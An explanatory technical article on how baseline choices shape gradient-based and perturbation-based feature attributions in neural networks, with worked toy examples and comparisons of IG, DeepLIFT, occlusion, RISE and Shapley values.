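# Evaluating baselines for attribution methods in neural network interpretability

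## Attribution methods and the need for a baseline

An attribution method scores each part of an input to a neural network by how much that part raised or lowered one of the network's outputs. Researchers have applied these methods to networks for retinal scans, heart recordings and molecules to check what the networks rely on. Most of the methods compare the actual input with an artificial one, called the baseline, that stands for missing information. Different choices of baseline can produce different explanations of the same prediction from the same network.

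### Scores for one photograph

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, ran a photograph of a goldfinch through Inception V4, an image classifier. This network assigns each image to one of 1,000 classes, such as "goldfinch" or "killer whale", which come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Inception V4's top prediction is correct for over 80% of ImageNet's validation images, and it was correct for the goldfinch.

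The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final step converts the 1,000 logits into probabilities, but researchers often explain the logit of a single class, so they can treat the network as a function that takes a picture and returns one number. The individual input values are called features. In a photograph, a feature is a pixel or, strictly, the amount of red, green or blue at a pixel. In a patient's record, it could be an age or a blood-sugar level.

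An attribution is a score for one feature on one input. A large positive score means the feature raised the goldfinch logit, a large negative score means it lowered the logit, and a score near zero means it made little difference. An attribution map is an image made by combining the three colour scores at each pixel. Sturmfels and colleagues drew their maps without the sign, so bright pixels are those that strongly raised or lowered the logit.

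Some of these maps look odd. The goldfinch map highlights parts of the green background, and the killer whale map leaves the black parts of the animal dark. The network may use the foliage and ignore the whale's back. But the method behind these maps uses a black image as its baseline, so it gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network does with it. Someone who doesn't know the baseline can't tell whether the whale's back is dark because of the network or the method.

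### Compared with what?

The most direct way to score pixels is to use the gradient of the logit, which needs no baseline. Each feature's score is the rate at which the logit would change if that feature changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. One backward pass computes all the scores, and some of the earliest attribution maps were images of the gradient.

However, a slope measures how sensitive the classifier's output is to a pixel, which is different from how much that pixel contributed to the output. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) illustrates this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The slopes are these weights, so the gradient map is the same for every image, whether it shows a goldfinch or a blank wall.

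Deep networks are not linear, and Fong and Vedaldi think the problem is smaller for them but still present. Deep networks also saturate. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a toy network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, together they account for the entire output, yet the slope with respect to each is zero, and resetting just one of them to 0 doesn't change the output either. Inception V4 behaves similarly. When Sturmfels and colleagues faded a photograph in from the baseline, the score for the correct class rose steeply in the first faint images and then levelled off, leaving hardly any slope at the full photograph.

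People usually want to know how a network got from no sign of a goldfinch to a confident prediction of "goldfinch", which assumes a starting point. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution relative to such a baseline. They justify this by the way people assign blame, which involves imagining the outcome without the thing held responsible. For example, someone who blames a car crash on the unusual road the driver took home is comparing it with the usual road.

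Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identify this reasoning with the "method of difference", one of five ways of inferring a cause that the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill set out. They also look to psychology to learn which comparison people make, but find less help there. According to Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory (1986), people compare an event with what they regard as normal, which varies with their experience. An earlier study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky is a little more useful. It found that when people imagine a bad event turning out differently, they tend to replace a surprising detail with a more likely one. Covert and colleagues take this as some support for plausible comparisons over arbitrary ones, though they admit that their reading of the psychology is far from complete.

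A baseline also defines the quantity that the method divides up, which is the output on the input minus the output on the baseline. Suppose the goldfinch logit is 12 for the photograph and 2 for a black image. The attributions then divide 10 points among everything that distinguishes the photograph from the black image, including the foliage. If the baseline is instead a photograph of the same branch without the bird, with a logit of 5, the attributions divide only 7 points, and these can go only to the pixels where the two photographs differ, which are those of the bird. Both results are correct, because they explain the logit relative to different baselines.

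Weather models clearly show that choosing a baseline means choosing a question. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes the question clear, but adds that a "null" state of the atmosphere is ambiguous. The baseline could be the long-term average for that day of the year, a reference forecast, or another run from the same batch of forecasts. A forecaster needs the average to explain why tomorrow looks wetter than a normal June day, but needs the other run to explain why two runs disagree.

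Shrikumar and colleagues' rule of thumb for choosing a baseline is to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Some people who use an attribution method choose a baseline without knowing it. For example, a popular refinement of the plain gradient multiplies the gradient for each pixel by the pixel's value, which Shrikumar and colleagues point out amounts to a comparison with an input of all zeros. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state more generally in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every method whose scores are meant to add up to a prediction has a reference point, whether or not it is stated.

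### A picture with a hole in it

The obvious comparison for a feature would be the same input with that feature left out. Missingness is the term for a feature's absence from an input that the model must still process. Most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*). They need a number in every position, so "leaving out" a feature means replacing its value with some other number.

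Zero is the usual baseline, but it is a value like any other. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that uses blood sugar as a feature, where a value of zero would describe a dying patient rather than an untested one.

With images the difficulty is easier to overlook, because people see a black patch as missing content. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) give the example of a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms, where we might want to know how much the prediction depends on the owner. A convolutional network such as Inception V4 slides small filters across the whole image, so the owner's pixels must be replaced with something. Jain and colleagues blacked out random 16-by-16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and tested ResNet-50, another convolutional network, on the results. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes,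 including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image blacked out, most of its predictions had little to do with what was still visible. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, which suggests that the network was responding to the pattern of black squares rather than the loss of the dog.

Such a picture is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it is unlike the data the model learned from, so the output on it may reveal little about the model's normal behaviour. Fong and Vedaldi found an extreme case when they used an algorithm to search for the smallest deletion that would make a network's top predictions collapse. On one photograph, the sensible solution would have been to cover a pole, but the algorithm drew sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. The marks lowered the scores but didn't show what the network had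 used in the original photograph.

Vision transformers are a partial exception. They cut an image into patches and process the patches as a set, so a researcher can drop some of them. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested mostly kept its prediction, or changed it to a related one, when large parts of the picture were removed. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more photographs that a transformer classifies correctly after similar removals but ResNet-50 does not. Dropping patches helps methods that switch whole patches on and off, but not methods that need intermediate images between "absent" and "present", since a patch cannot be partly dropped. Another remedy is to retrain the network on images with gaps. This takes a lot of computation for a large model and, as *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*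 (2026) points out, is impossible for a model that outsiders can only query over the internet.

### Following the slope or changing the input

Attribution methods fall into two broad families, which use the baseline differently. Gradient-based methods use the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input. The plain gradient is measured at the input alone, while the methods that deal with saturation also use a baseline. Integrated gradients (IG), for instance, adds up the gradients along a straight line that starts at the baseline and ends at the input. Perturbation-based methods change part of the input and measure the effect on the output. For example, a grey square is placed over the goldfinch's head, the network is run again, and the drop in the logit is recorded before the square is moved to a new position. In these methods, the baseline is whatever fills the covered region.

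Perturbation works on any model that returns an output, but each change requires another run of the network. Gradients take little compute but require access to the model's internals. The two families overlap somewhat, since a gradient can be viewed as the effect of an infinitely small perturbation. Covert and colleagues count 26 methods that work by simulating the removal of features. Some of these methods replace the features with zeros or blur the region. Others use a generative model to fill in plausible content, average over many possible values, or train a separate model for each set of remaining features.

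### The second reference value

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. An attribution can have one without the other. When Fong and Vedaldi applied their method to a photograph that a network had labelled "chocolate sauce", it picked out a spoon, where most people would expect the jar of sauce. But covering the spoon lowered the score more than covering the jar did, so the attribution was faithful despite being implausible. When they looked through ImageNet's chocolate-sauce pictures, the pictures appeared to contain more spoons than jars.

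Covering the spoon was a small test of faithfulness, and the common tests do the same thing systematically: they remove the pixels with the highest attributions and record how fast the output falls. But a test that removes pixels has to put something in their place, exactly as the methods do. A reference value therefore enters twice, once in the method that produces the explanation and once in the test that grades it. The literature tends to call both of them "baseline", which invites confusion. In what follows, "baseline" means only the reference input of the attribution method, and "replacement value" means whatever a test puts where a removed feature was. (Neither has to do with the other common use of "baseline" in machine learning, for a simple method that a new one ought to beat.)

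The choice of baseline can decide which attribution method scores best. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tests integrated gradients (IG) on 500 ImageNet photographs with three baselines, using a measure where higher is better. IG scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with an image of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Guided IG, a variant that takes a different path from the baseline to the input, scored higher than plain IG with the first two baselines and lower with the blurred one.

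In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) instead varied the value that the test puts in place of removed pixels. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed with this value. The replacement value can also interact with the attribution method's baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues noticed that a blurred baseline did especially well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, and wondered whether other baselines would benefit in the same way from a matching test.

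### From a setting to a subject

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) first described DeepLIFT, a method that explains a difference from a reference by passing differences backwards through the network layer by layer. Four papers from the spring of 2017 then framed most of the later discussion. In their full account of DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues left users to choose the reference from their knowledge of the field. They used black, the background of the images, for handwritten digits, and either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence itself for DNA. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced IG, with a black image as the natural baseline for object recognition. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, which builds on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, and handles an absent feature by averaging over the values it might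 have taken. They also showed that six earlier methods, including DeepLIFT, share one mathematical form. Fong and Vedaldi focused on how to delete part of an image. They compared a constant colour, random noise and blur, and argued that the meaning of an explanation depends on the meaning of the changes behind it.

In all four, the baseline was one part of a larger proposal. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) studied the baseline itself. They observed that IG was already being used on medical images, though there was little research on how its baseline affected the results, and they questioned why a black image should count as a natural choice. They compared several alternatives without naming a best one. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, extended the question to tabular data. They found that an all-zero baseline was still often used there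 and showed that the choice of baseline could change the results markedly.

Researchers also disagree about how to choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advised users to check that the model's output on the baseline is close to zero. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects that advice, partly because a black image fails the check for a network that draws boxes around objects, and argues that users may choose any image that suits their purpose. The check does make attributions easier to interpret. When the output on the baseline is near zero, users can read the attributions as shares of the prediction itself, without considering the baseline. Otherwise, the attributions are shares of the difference between the outputs on the input and the baseline, and they mean little to anyone who doesn't know which baseline was used.

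## How the baseline shapes gradient-based attributions

Researchers added baselines to gradient-based methods largely to deal with saturation. The smallest example comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. Their network has one input and one ReLU, a standard unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output is 0 at x = 0, rises with a slope of 1 until x = 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map gives x a score of zero. Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives zero, since 2 times 0 is 0. Yet x is the only input, and changing it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues say that the gradient fails a requirement they call sensitivity, which is that a feature must get a nonzero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and have different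 outputs.

### Adding up slopes along a line

IG meets the requirement by using the slope at every point between the baseline and the input. For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The expression x′ + α(x − x′) gives a path from the baseline, at α = 0, to the input, at α = 1, through blends of the two. With a black baseline, a photograph gradually fades in from black along this path. The integral is the average gradient for feature i over the path. Multiplying this average slope by the factor in front, which is the feature's change from its baseline value, converts it into an amount of output.

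In the ReLU example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole output. With a baseline of 1, the entire path lies on the flat part and the score is 0 again. So IG avoids the saturation problem only if the baseline lies outside the saturated region.

The scores also add up, a property called completeness:

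$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, each feature contributes to the output's rate of change by the output's slope with respect to that feature times the speed at which the feature is changing. Summing these contributions over all features and integrating along the path gives the total change in the output. This is true wherever the path starts, so completeness holds for every baseline.

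Software can't compute the integral exactly for a real network, so it averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. In the ReLU example, one step gives a score of 0, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. Completeness provides a way to check whether there are enough steps. The scores should sum to F(x) − F(x′), so a large gap between the two means that more steps are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 for their photographs. There is no fixed threshold for a large gap, and they suggest comparing the gap with the size of the output.

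### One product, many explanations

Passing this check does not show whether the baseline was sensible. For example, the function f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (2, 3) could be the area of a rectangle 2 wide and 3 high. The slope with respect to each side is the length of the other side.

From the baseline (0, 0), both sides grow together. The width grows by 2 while the height averages 1.5, so the width scores 3. The height grows by 3 while the width averages 1, so the height also scores 3. From (1, 0), the width grows by only 1 while the height still averages 1.5, so the width scores 1.5. The width now averages 1.5, so the height scores 4.5. From (2, 0), the width doesn't change, so it scores 0 and the height scores 6.

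| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x₁ (width) | Score of x₂ (height) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (4, 0) | 0 | −3 | 9 | 6 |

In the last row, the width has a negative score, which is reasonable if the comparison is with something 4 wide. The scores sum to 6 in every row, so completeness doesn't help to choose between these baselines. The advice to pick a baseline with an output near zero doesn't help either, because the output is exactly zero for all of them. Sarpong and Commey use the same function at (1, 1) and count each split as valid for its own baseline. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same effect on simulated data, where features with large scores under one baseline could be irrelevant under another.

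Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline to carry no signal, as well as give an output near zero. They point out that someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that image were the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, the attributions could contain artefacts of the altered microscope. In their view, a black image and an image of random noise both carry no signal, though they think black may give cleaner pictures of edges. The formula doesn't define "no signal", so deciding what qualifies requires a judgement about the data.

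### Features that match the baseline

In the (2, 0) row, the width scores zero, although doubling it would double the area. The factor (x − x′) makes the score zero for any feature that equals its baseline value, however steep the slope.

Sturmfels and colleagues extend their blood-sugar example to an imagined patient whose level is 0. The model correctly flags the patient as being in danger, but IG with an all-zero baseline gives blood sugar a score of zero. The same thing happens in images with whatever colour the user picks for the baseline. If the baseline is plain blue, blue pixels get no score, even when they make up the main object.

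Features close to the baseline also lose attribution, because the input-minus-baseline factor is small. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* applies IG to the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three variables whose states trace out a butterfly shape. With the average state as the baseline, all three variables scored low around the centre of the butterfly. States there tend to lie near the average, so IG would tend to give the variables low scores there in any case.

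Sturmfels and colleagues answer this complaint themselves. They argue that a baseline represents missing features, and that a method should not highlight them. Sarpong and Commey list the same requirement among the axioms behind SHAP. It also makes sense of the rectangle example, since an explanation of how the rectangle differs from a flat line 2 wide should mention only its height.

The reply works when the baseline value means absence, as black does in the background of a handwritten digit. It fails for the killer whale, whose black back is part of the evidence, and for the patient, whose zero is a measurement. Black can be background in one part of a photograph and whale in another, so no single colour solves the problem. Expected gradients reduces the problem by averaging over many baselines, since a pixel is unlikely to match all of them.

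### References in DeepLIFT and gradient-times-input

DeepLIFT handles saturation in a single backward pass. It runs the network on the baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the reference, and then on the input, and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two. For a unit such as a ReLU, the "Rescale" rule replaces the slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Multiplying these ratios backwards through the layers gives a score for each feature.

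In the ReLU example with a reference of 0, the ReLU's input changes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The change in output divided by the change in input is 1/2, whereas the ReLU's slope at x = 2 is 0. The feature x changes by 2 and the two minus signs in the formula cancel, so x gets a score of 2 × 1/2 = 1, the same as with IG.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* why IG and DeepLIFT often agree. IG averages the gradient of the whole network along the path, while DeepLIFT averages the slope of each unit separately and then multiplies the averages. DeepLIFT takes much less computation and is usually a good approximation of IG, especially for simple networks, but the two can differ because a product of averages does not generally equal the average of the product.

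DeepLIFT's scores can depend on how a network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks that compute the same function and return 1 for the input (3, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients scores the features 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 in one and 2 and −1 in the other. The input, baseline and total are the same in each case, so the choice of baseline doesn't fully determine the explanation.

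Multiplication causes a different problem. In Ancona and colleagues' formulation, DeepLIFT with a reference of (0, 0) gives each side of the rectangle a score of 6, so the scores add up to 12 even though the area is 6. They found that DeepLIFT failed to give meaningful results on recurrent networks with gates, which multiply signals together.

Gradient-times-input implicitly uses an all-zero baseline. It is equivalent to IG from zero with a single step taken at the input, so it has the errors of a very coarse sum. It gives the saturated x a score of 0 and, like DeepLIFT, gives each side of the rectangle 6. Shrikumar and colleagues describe another failure, with a ReLU that outputs zero until its input passes 10. At an input of 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but gradient-times-input assigns 10.01 to the feature and −10 to the unit's bias, which is a constant and not part of the input. DeepLIFT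 and IG from zero both assign 0.01 to the feature.

For some networks, a single step is enough to compute IG from a zero baseline. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that IG from zero equals gradient-times-input whenever scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, and *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* adds that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a zero reference also equals gradient-times-input for these networks. Because all three methods give the same attributions on such a network, their agreement is no evidence that zero was a good baseline.

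### The case for the all-zero image

*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, by Yongjin Cui and Xiaohui Fan, argues for the all-zero baseline, unlike most papers that use it. Cui and Fan reason that people describing what is in a picture implicitly compare it with a black image, whose pixel values are all zero, and that a network reads the same pixel values.

They reject the near-zero check because they think users should choose a baseline input and accept whatever output it produces. For DETR, the box-drawing network in their main example, searching for an image that brings both the boxes and the class scores to zero is nearly hopeless, because deep networks are hard to run in reverse. They think the check only looked workable because IG's inventors mostly explained classifiers, whose final step pushes the probabilities of unlikely classes towards zero. This is a fair objection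 to the check as a general rule, and it is consistent with the rectangle example, where the check excluded nothing.

The implicit baseline is harder to interpret when a method starts at an intermediate layer. ODAM, a method for explaining object detectors, multiplies the gradient by the activations of such a layer, so its implicit baseline is a layer of zeros. Nobody knows which image, if any, would produce that layer. Cui and Fan instead pass a black image through the first part of the network and use the resulting activations as the baseline for IG on the rest.

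The argument for zero itself is weaker, because what zero represents depends on the encoding. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network whose first-layer biases cancel the shift. The two networks have identical weights, make identical predictions and are both 98.3% accurate. IG with an all-zero baseline still gave them different attribution maps. In the second encoding black is −1, so a baseline of zeros is a white image.

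When Kindermans and colleagues defined the baseline as the darkest value in the data, the maps matched again. The fix failed when they shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, and the checkerboard appeared in the attributions. IG's scores don't change if the baseline is shifted in the same way as the data, because the gradients and the differences between input and baseline stay the same. This is a reason to specify the baseline as an image and encode it the same way as the data. Cui and Fan's argument from human vision supports a black baseline, which is the same as zero only in some encodings.

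Cui and Fan also propose grading attribution methods only by their attribution error, the gap between the sum of the scores and the difference in output that the scores are meant to explain. IG users already check this gap when they decide how many steps to take. Cui and Fan reject comparisons with human judgement, which assume that people and the network both attend to the right things. They also reject tests that remove parts of the input, because parts work together. For example, a child needs both parents, so a test that removed one parent at a time would give each of them full credit.

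On 1,194 photographs, the error for DETR's class logit was 15.8 with ODAM, 2.7 with IG starting from an early stage of the network and 0.5 with IG starting from a later one. The IG runs took about 116 and 30 minutes, compared with 3 for ODAM. Cui and Fan concede that the comparison is not strictly fair because the methods have different baselines. Still, ODAM's error shows that a single gradient step can miss the total badly in a real network.

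The rectangle example shows, however, that attribution error is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. Exact IG has zero error from the baselines (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), even though the width's score changes from 3 to 1.5 to 0. A method that gave the width 100 and the height −94 would also have zero error, as would one that ignored the network's gradients and divided the output difference equally among an image's pixels.

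Ranking baselines by this error would be misleading. With ten steps, IG's error on the rectangle is 0.6 from (0, 0), 0.3 from (1, 0) and 0 from (2, 0), simply because the slopes that matter vary less along the later paths. Using the input as its own baseline always gives zero error, because every feature gets an attribution of zero, which explains nothing. Cui and Fan don't propose choosing baselines by their error, but for the same reason their measure can't support their preference for a black baseline.

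Their own results also suggest this. They ran IG from five stages of VGG, an image classifier, and found small errors at every stage, although the maps from early and late stages looked very different. They conclude that all the stages explain the output equally well. A simpler reading is that the error measures only the total of the scores, not how it is divided among features. Their definition of IG confuses the two by setting the score of one feature equal to the whole output difference, which is true only of the sum. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) repeats this mistake and calls the scheme "a more rigorous improvement to IG".

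### Changing the path

The baseline fixes where the path starts, but many paths lead from there to the input. Suppose the rectangle starts at (0, 0) and grows to its full width before gaining any height. The area stays 0 while the width grows, so the width scores 0 and the height scores 6. Growing the height first gives the width 6 and the height 0, while IG's straight line gives each 3. Changing the path can therefore alter the split as much as changing the baseline can, but it can't alter the total, which depends only on the two endpoints.

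Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight line by showing that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. For the area of a 2-by-2 square, it gives the two sides the same score, while growing one side at a time does not. Other researchers later found counterexamples to some of the original claims that IG is unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) restores uniqueness results with four sets of axioms, each of which singles out IG within a class of methods. These results address how to divide credit once a baseline is given, but they don't help anyone choose the baseline.

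Methods that change the path usually aim to reduce noise. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues observed in *Guided Integrated Gradients* that the straight line can pass through regions where irrelevant pixels have steep gradients, which then accumulate in the attribution map. Their method, Guided IG, starts from the same baseline but chooses the path adaptively. At each step, it considers the pixels that have not yet reached their final values and moves only the 10% or so with the smallest gradients towards their values in the photograph. Guided IG still satisfies completeness, but it also still gives no attribution to pixels that match the baseline, such as black pixels with a black baseline, because their values never change along the path.

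Kapishnikov and colleagues also varied the path and the baseline separately, and scored the maps by how well they picked out regions that people had marked (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For an Inception network on ImageNet, IG scored 0.655 with a black baseline and 0.689 when averaged over two random ones. Guided IG scored 0.712 with only the black baseline. On 165 retinal scans, however, switching from IG to Guided IG lowered the black-baseline score from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the path back to the straight line at 20 points raised it to 0.863. The measure rewards agreement with people, so it assesses plausibility more than faithfulness, but the results show that a path that raises the score on one kind of image can lower it on another.

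Blur IG, introduced in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), changes both the baseline and the path. It replaces the fade from black with a gradual sharpening that starts from a copy of the photograph so blurred that it carries no information. A black pixel on the whale's back can get a nonzero score because heavy blurring mixes in the lighter water around it, so its value changes along the path. The blurred copy is a baseline, although Kapishnikov and colleagues list Blur IG as needing none, and the scores add up to the difference between the output on the photograph and the output on that copy. The user sets this baseline indirectly, by choosing how much to blur the photograph.

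## How the baseline shapes perturbation-based attributions

IG runs the network on blends of the baseline and the input, such as a dimmed photograph. Perturbation-based methods mostly run it on inputs in which some features keep their actual values and the rest have baseline values.

### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion, described earlier, moves a grey square over a photograph. Covert and colleagues list zeros as its replacement values, but the method works the same way with any baseline. The earlier rectangle has area f = x₁ × x₂, here with input (2, 3) and baseline (1, 0). Replacing the width with 1 lowers the area from 6 to 3, so the width scores 3. Replacing the height with 0 lowers the area from 6 to 0, so the height scores 6. The scores add up to 9, although the outputs at the input and the baseline differ by only 6. The surplus of 3 is the area of a strip 1 wide and 3 high, which occlusion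 counts twice because replacing either side removes it.

Occlusion can also undercount. In Shrikumar and colleagues' saturated toy network, it gives both inputs a score of zero.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many regions at once. Their method draws a coarse grid of random zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the photograph and shifts it by a random amount. It then multiplies the photograph by this mask, which dims the hidden areas to zero, and records the network's score for the class. After many masks, the score of a pixel λ is the average output over the masked images in which that pixel was visible:

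$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[f(I \odot M)\,\big|\,M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

Here I is the image, M is the mask and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues use coarse masks because hiding pixels independently can make the network's output change erratically and would allow too many possible masks to sample well. In a photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep.

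To adapt RISE to the rectangle, we can hide each side half the time and replace it with its value in the baseline (1, 0). When the width is visible, the area is 6 or 0, so the width's score is the average, 3. When the height is visible, the area is 6 or 3, so the height's score is 4.5. RISE doesn't subtract the output with the feature hidden, so even a pixel that the network ignores gets a score equal to the average output over all masks. The scores can therefore rank pixels, but they don't divide a difference in output among them.

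### Shapley values

Shapley values do divide it up. The method starts with every feature absent, adds the features one at a time and credits each with the change in output when it arrives. A feature's score is its average credit over all possible orders. For d features forming a set N, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

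The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The value function v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and this is where the baseline enters. In the simplest version, the absent features take their values from a single baseline x′:

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})$$

The rectangle's width and height can change in only two orders. If the width changes first, it goes from 1 to 2 while the height is still 0, which adds nothing, and the height then adds 6. If the height changes first, it adds 3, and the width then adds another 3. The averages are 1.5 for the width and 4.5 for the height.

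| Method, with baseline (1, 0) | Score of x₁ (width) | Score of x₂ (height) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| RISE, adapted | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Shapley | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

The Shapley scores satisfy completeness, and here they equal the IG scores from the same baseline, but the two methods do not always agree. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare them on (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). IG gives 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, in proportion to the inputs, while Shapley gives 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the IG split a bit more principled. They also note that on images the Shapley method is likely to create less realistic inputs, because it mixes black pixels with untouched ones.

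A feature that equals its baseline value scores zero, as with IG, because replacing it changes nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a bank explaining a refused loan could use this by setting the baseline age to the applicant's own age, so that the attributions go only to things the applicant can change.

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of features, and d features have 2ᵈ subsets. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, samples subsets and estimates the scores by weighted linear regression. It usually fills in the absent features from training examples instead of a single baseline. With a typical setting of 500 subsets and 100 training examples, one explanation can require 50,000 altered inputs.

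### Marginal and conditional replacement

Filling in from data raises a new question, which is whether the filling should fit the features that remain. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the options as one formula:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[f(x_S, X_{N \setminus S})\big]$$

The distribution q gives the values that replace absent features. With a single baseline, q has only one possible value. Marginal replacement draws the absent features from the data without considering the remaining features, while conditional replacement draws them only from cases that match the remaining features. Suppose a medical record keeps the entry "pregnant" but the patient's sex is absent. Marginal replacement will sometimes fill in "male", but conditional replacement will not.

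With marginal replacement, a feature's Shapley score is the average of its single-baseline Shapley scores over baselines drawn from the data. This average is therefore the perturbation-based counterpart of expected gradients.

A small example shows how much the two kinds of replacement can differ. Suppose the model is f = x₁, where x₁ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and x₂ always equals x₁. The input is (1, 1).

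| Features kept | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two replacement methods differ only in the third row. When x₂ = 1 is known, marginal replacement still sets x₁ to +1 or −1 at random, so the average output is 0. Conditional replacement sets x₁ to +1, the only value that occurs with x₂ = 1. With marginal replacement, x₁ adds 1 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the scores are (1, 0). With conditional replacement, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5).

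Each result is open to an obvious objection. The marginal calculation runs the model on (−1, 1), an input that never occurs, and the conditional calculation gives half the credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent, which pixels and medical measurements rarely are.

### True to the model or true to the data

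*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that both results are correct answers to different questions. Marginal scores are true to the model because only features the model uses can get credit, while conditional scores are true to the data because features that carry the same information share credit.

The difference matters when someone audits a model for fairness. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Conditional replacement still gave BMI some credit, because BMI is correlated with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help expose a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its developers left out, though they add that a simple correlation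 analysis could do the same. Sundararajan and Najmi object that it could lead an auditor to believe a model uses a forbidden feature when it does not. The two groups disagree about whether a model uses a feature only when it takes it as an input, or also when it benefits from the information that feature carries.

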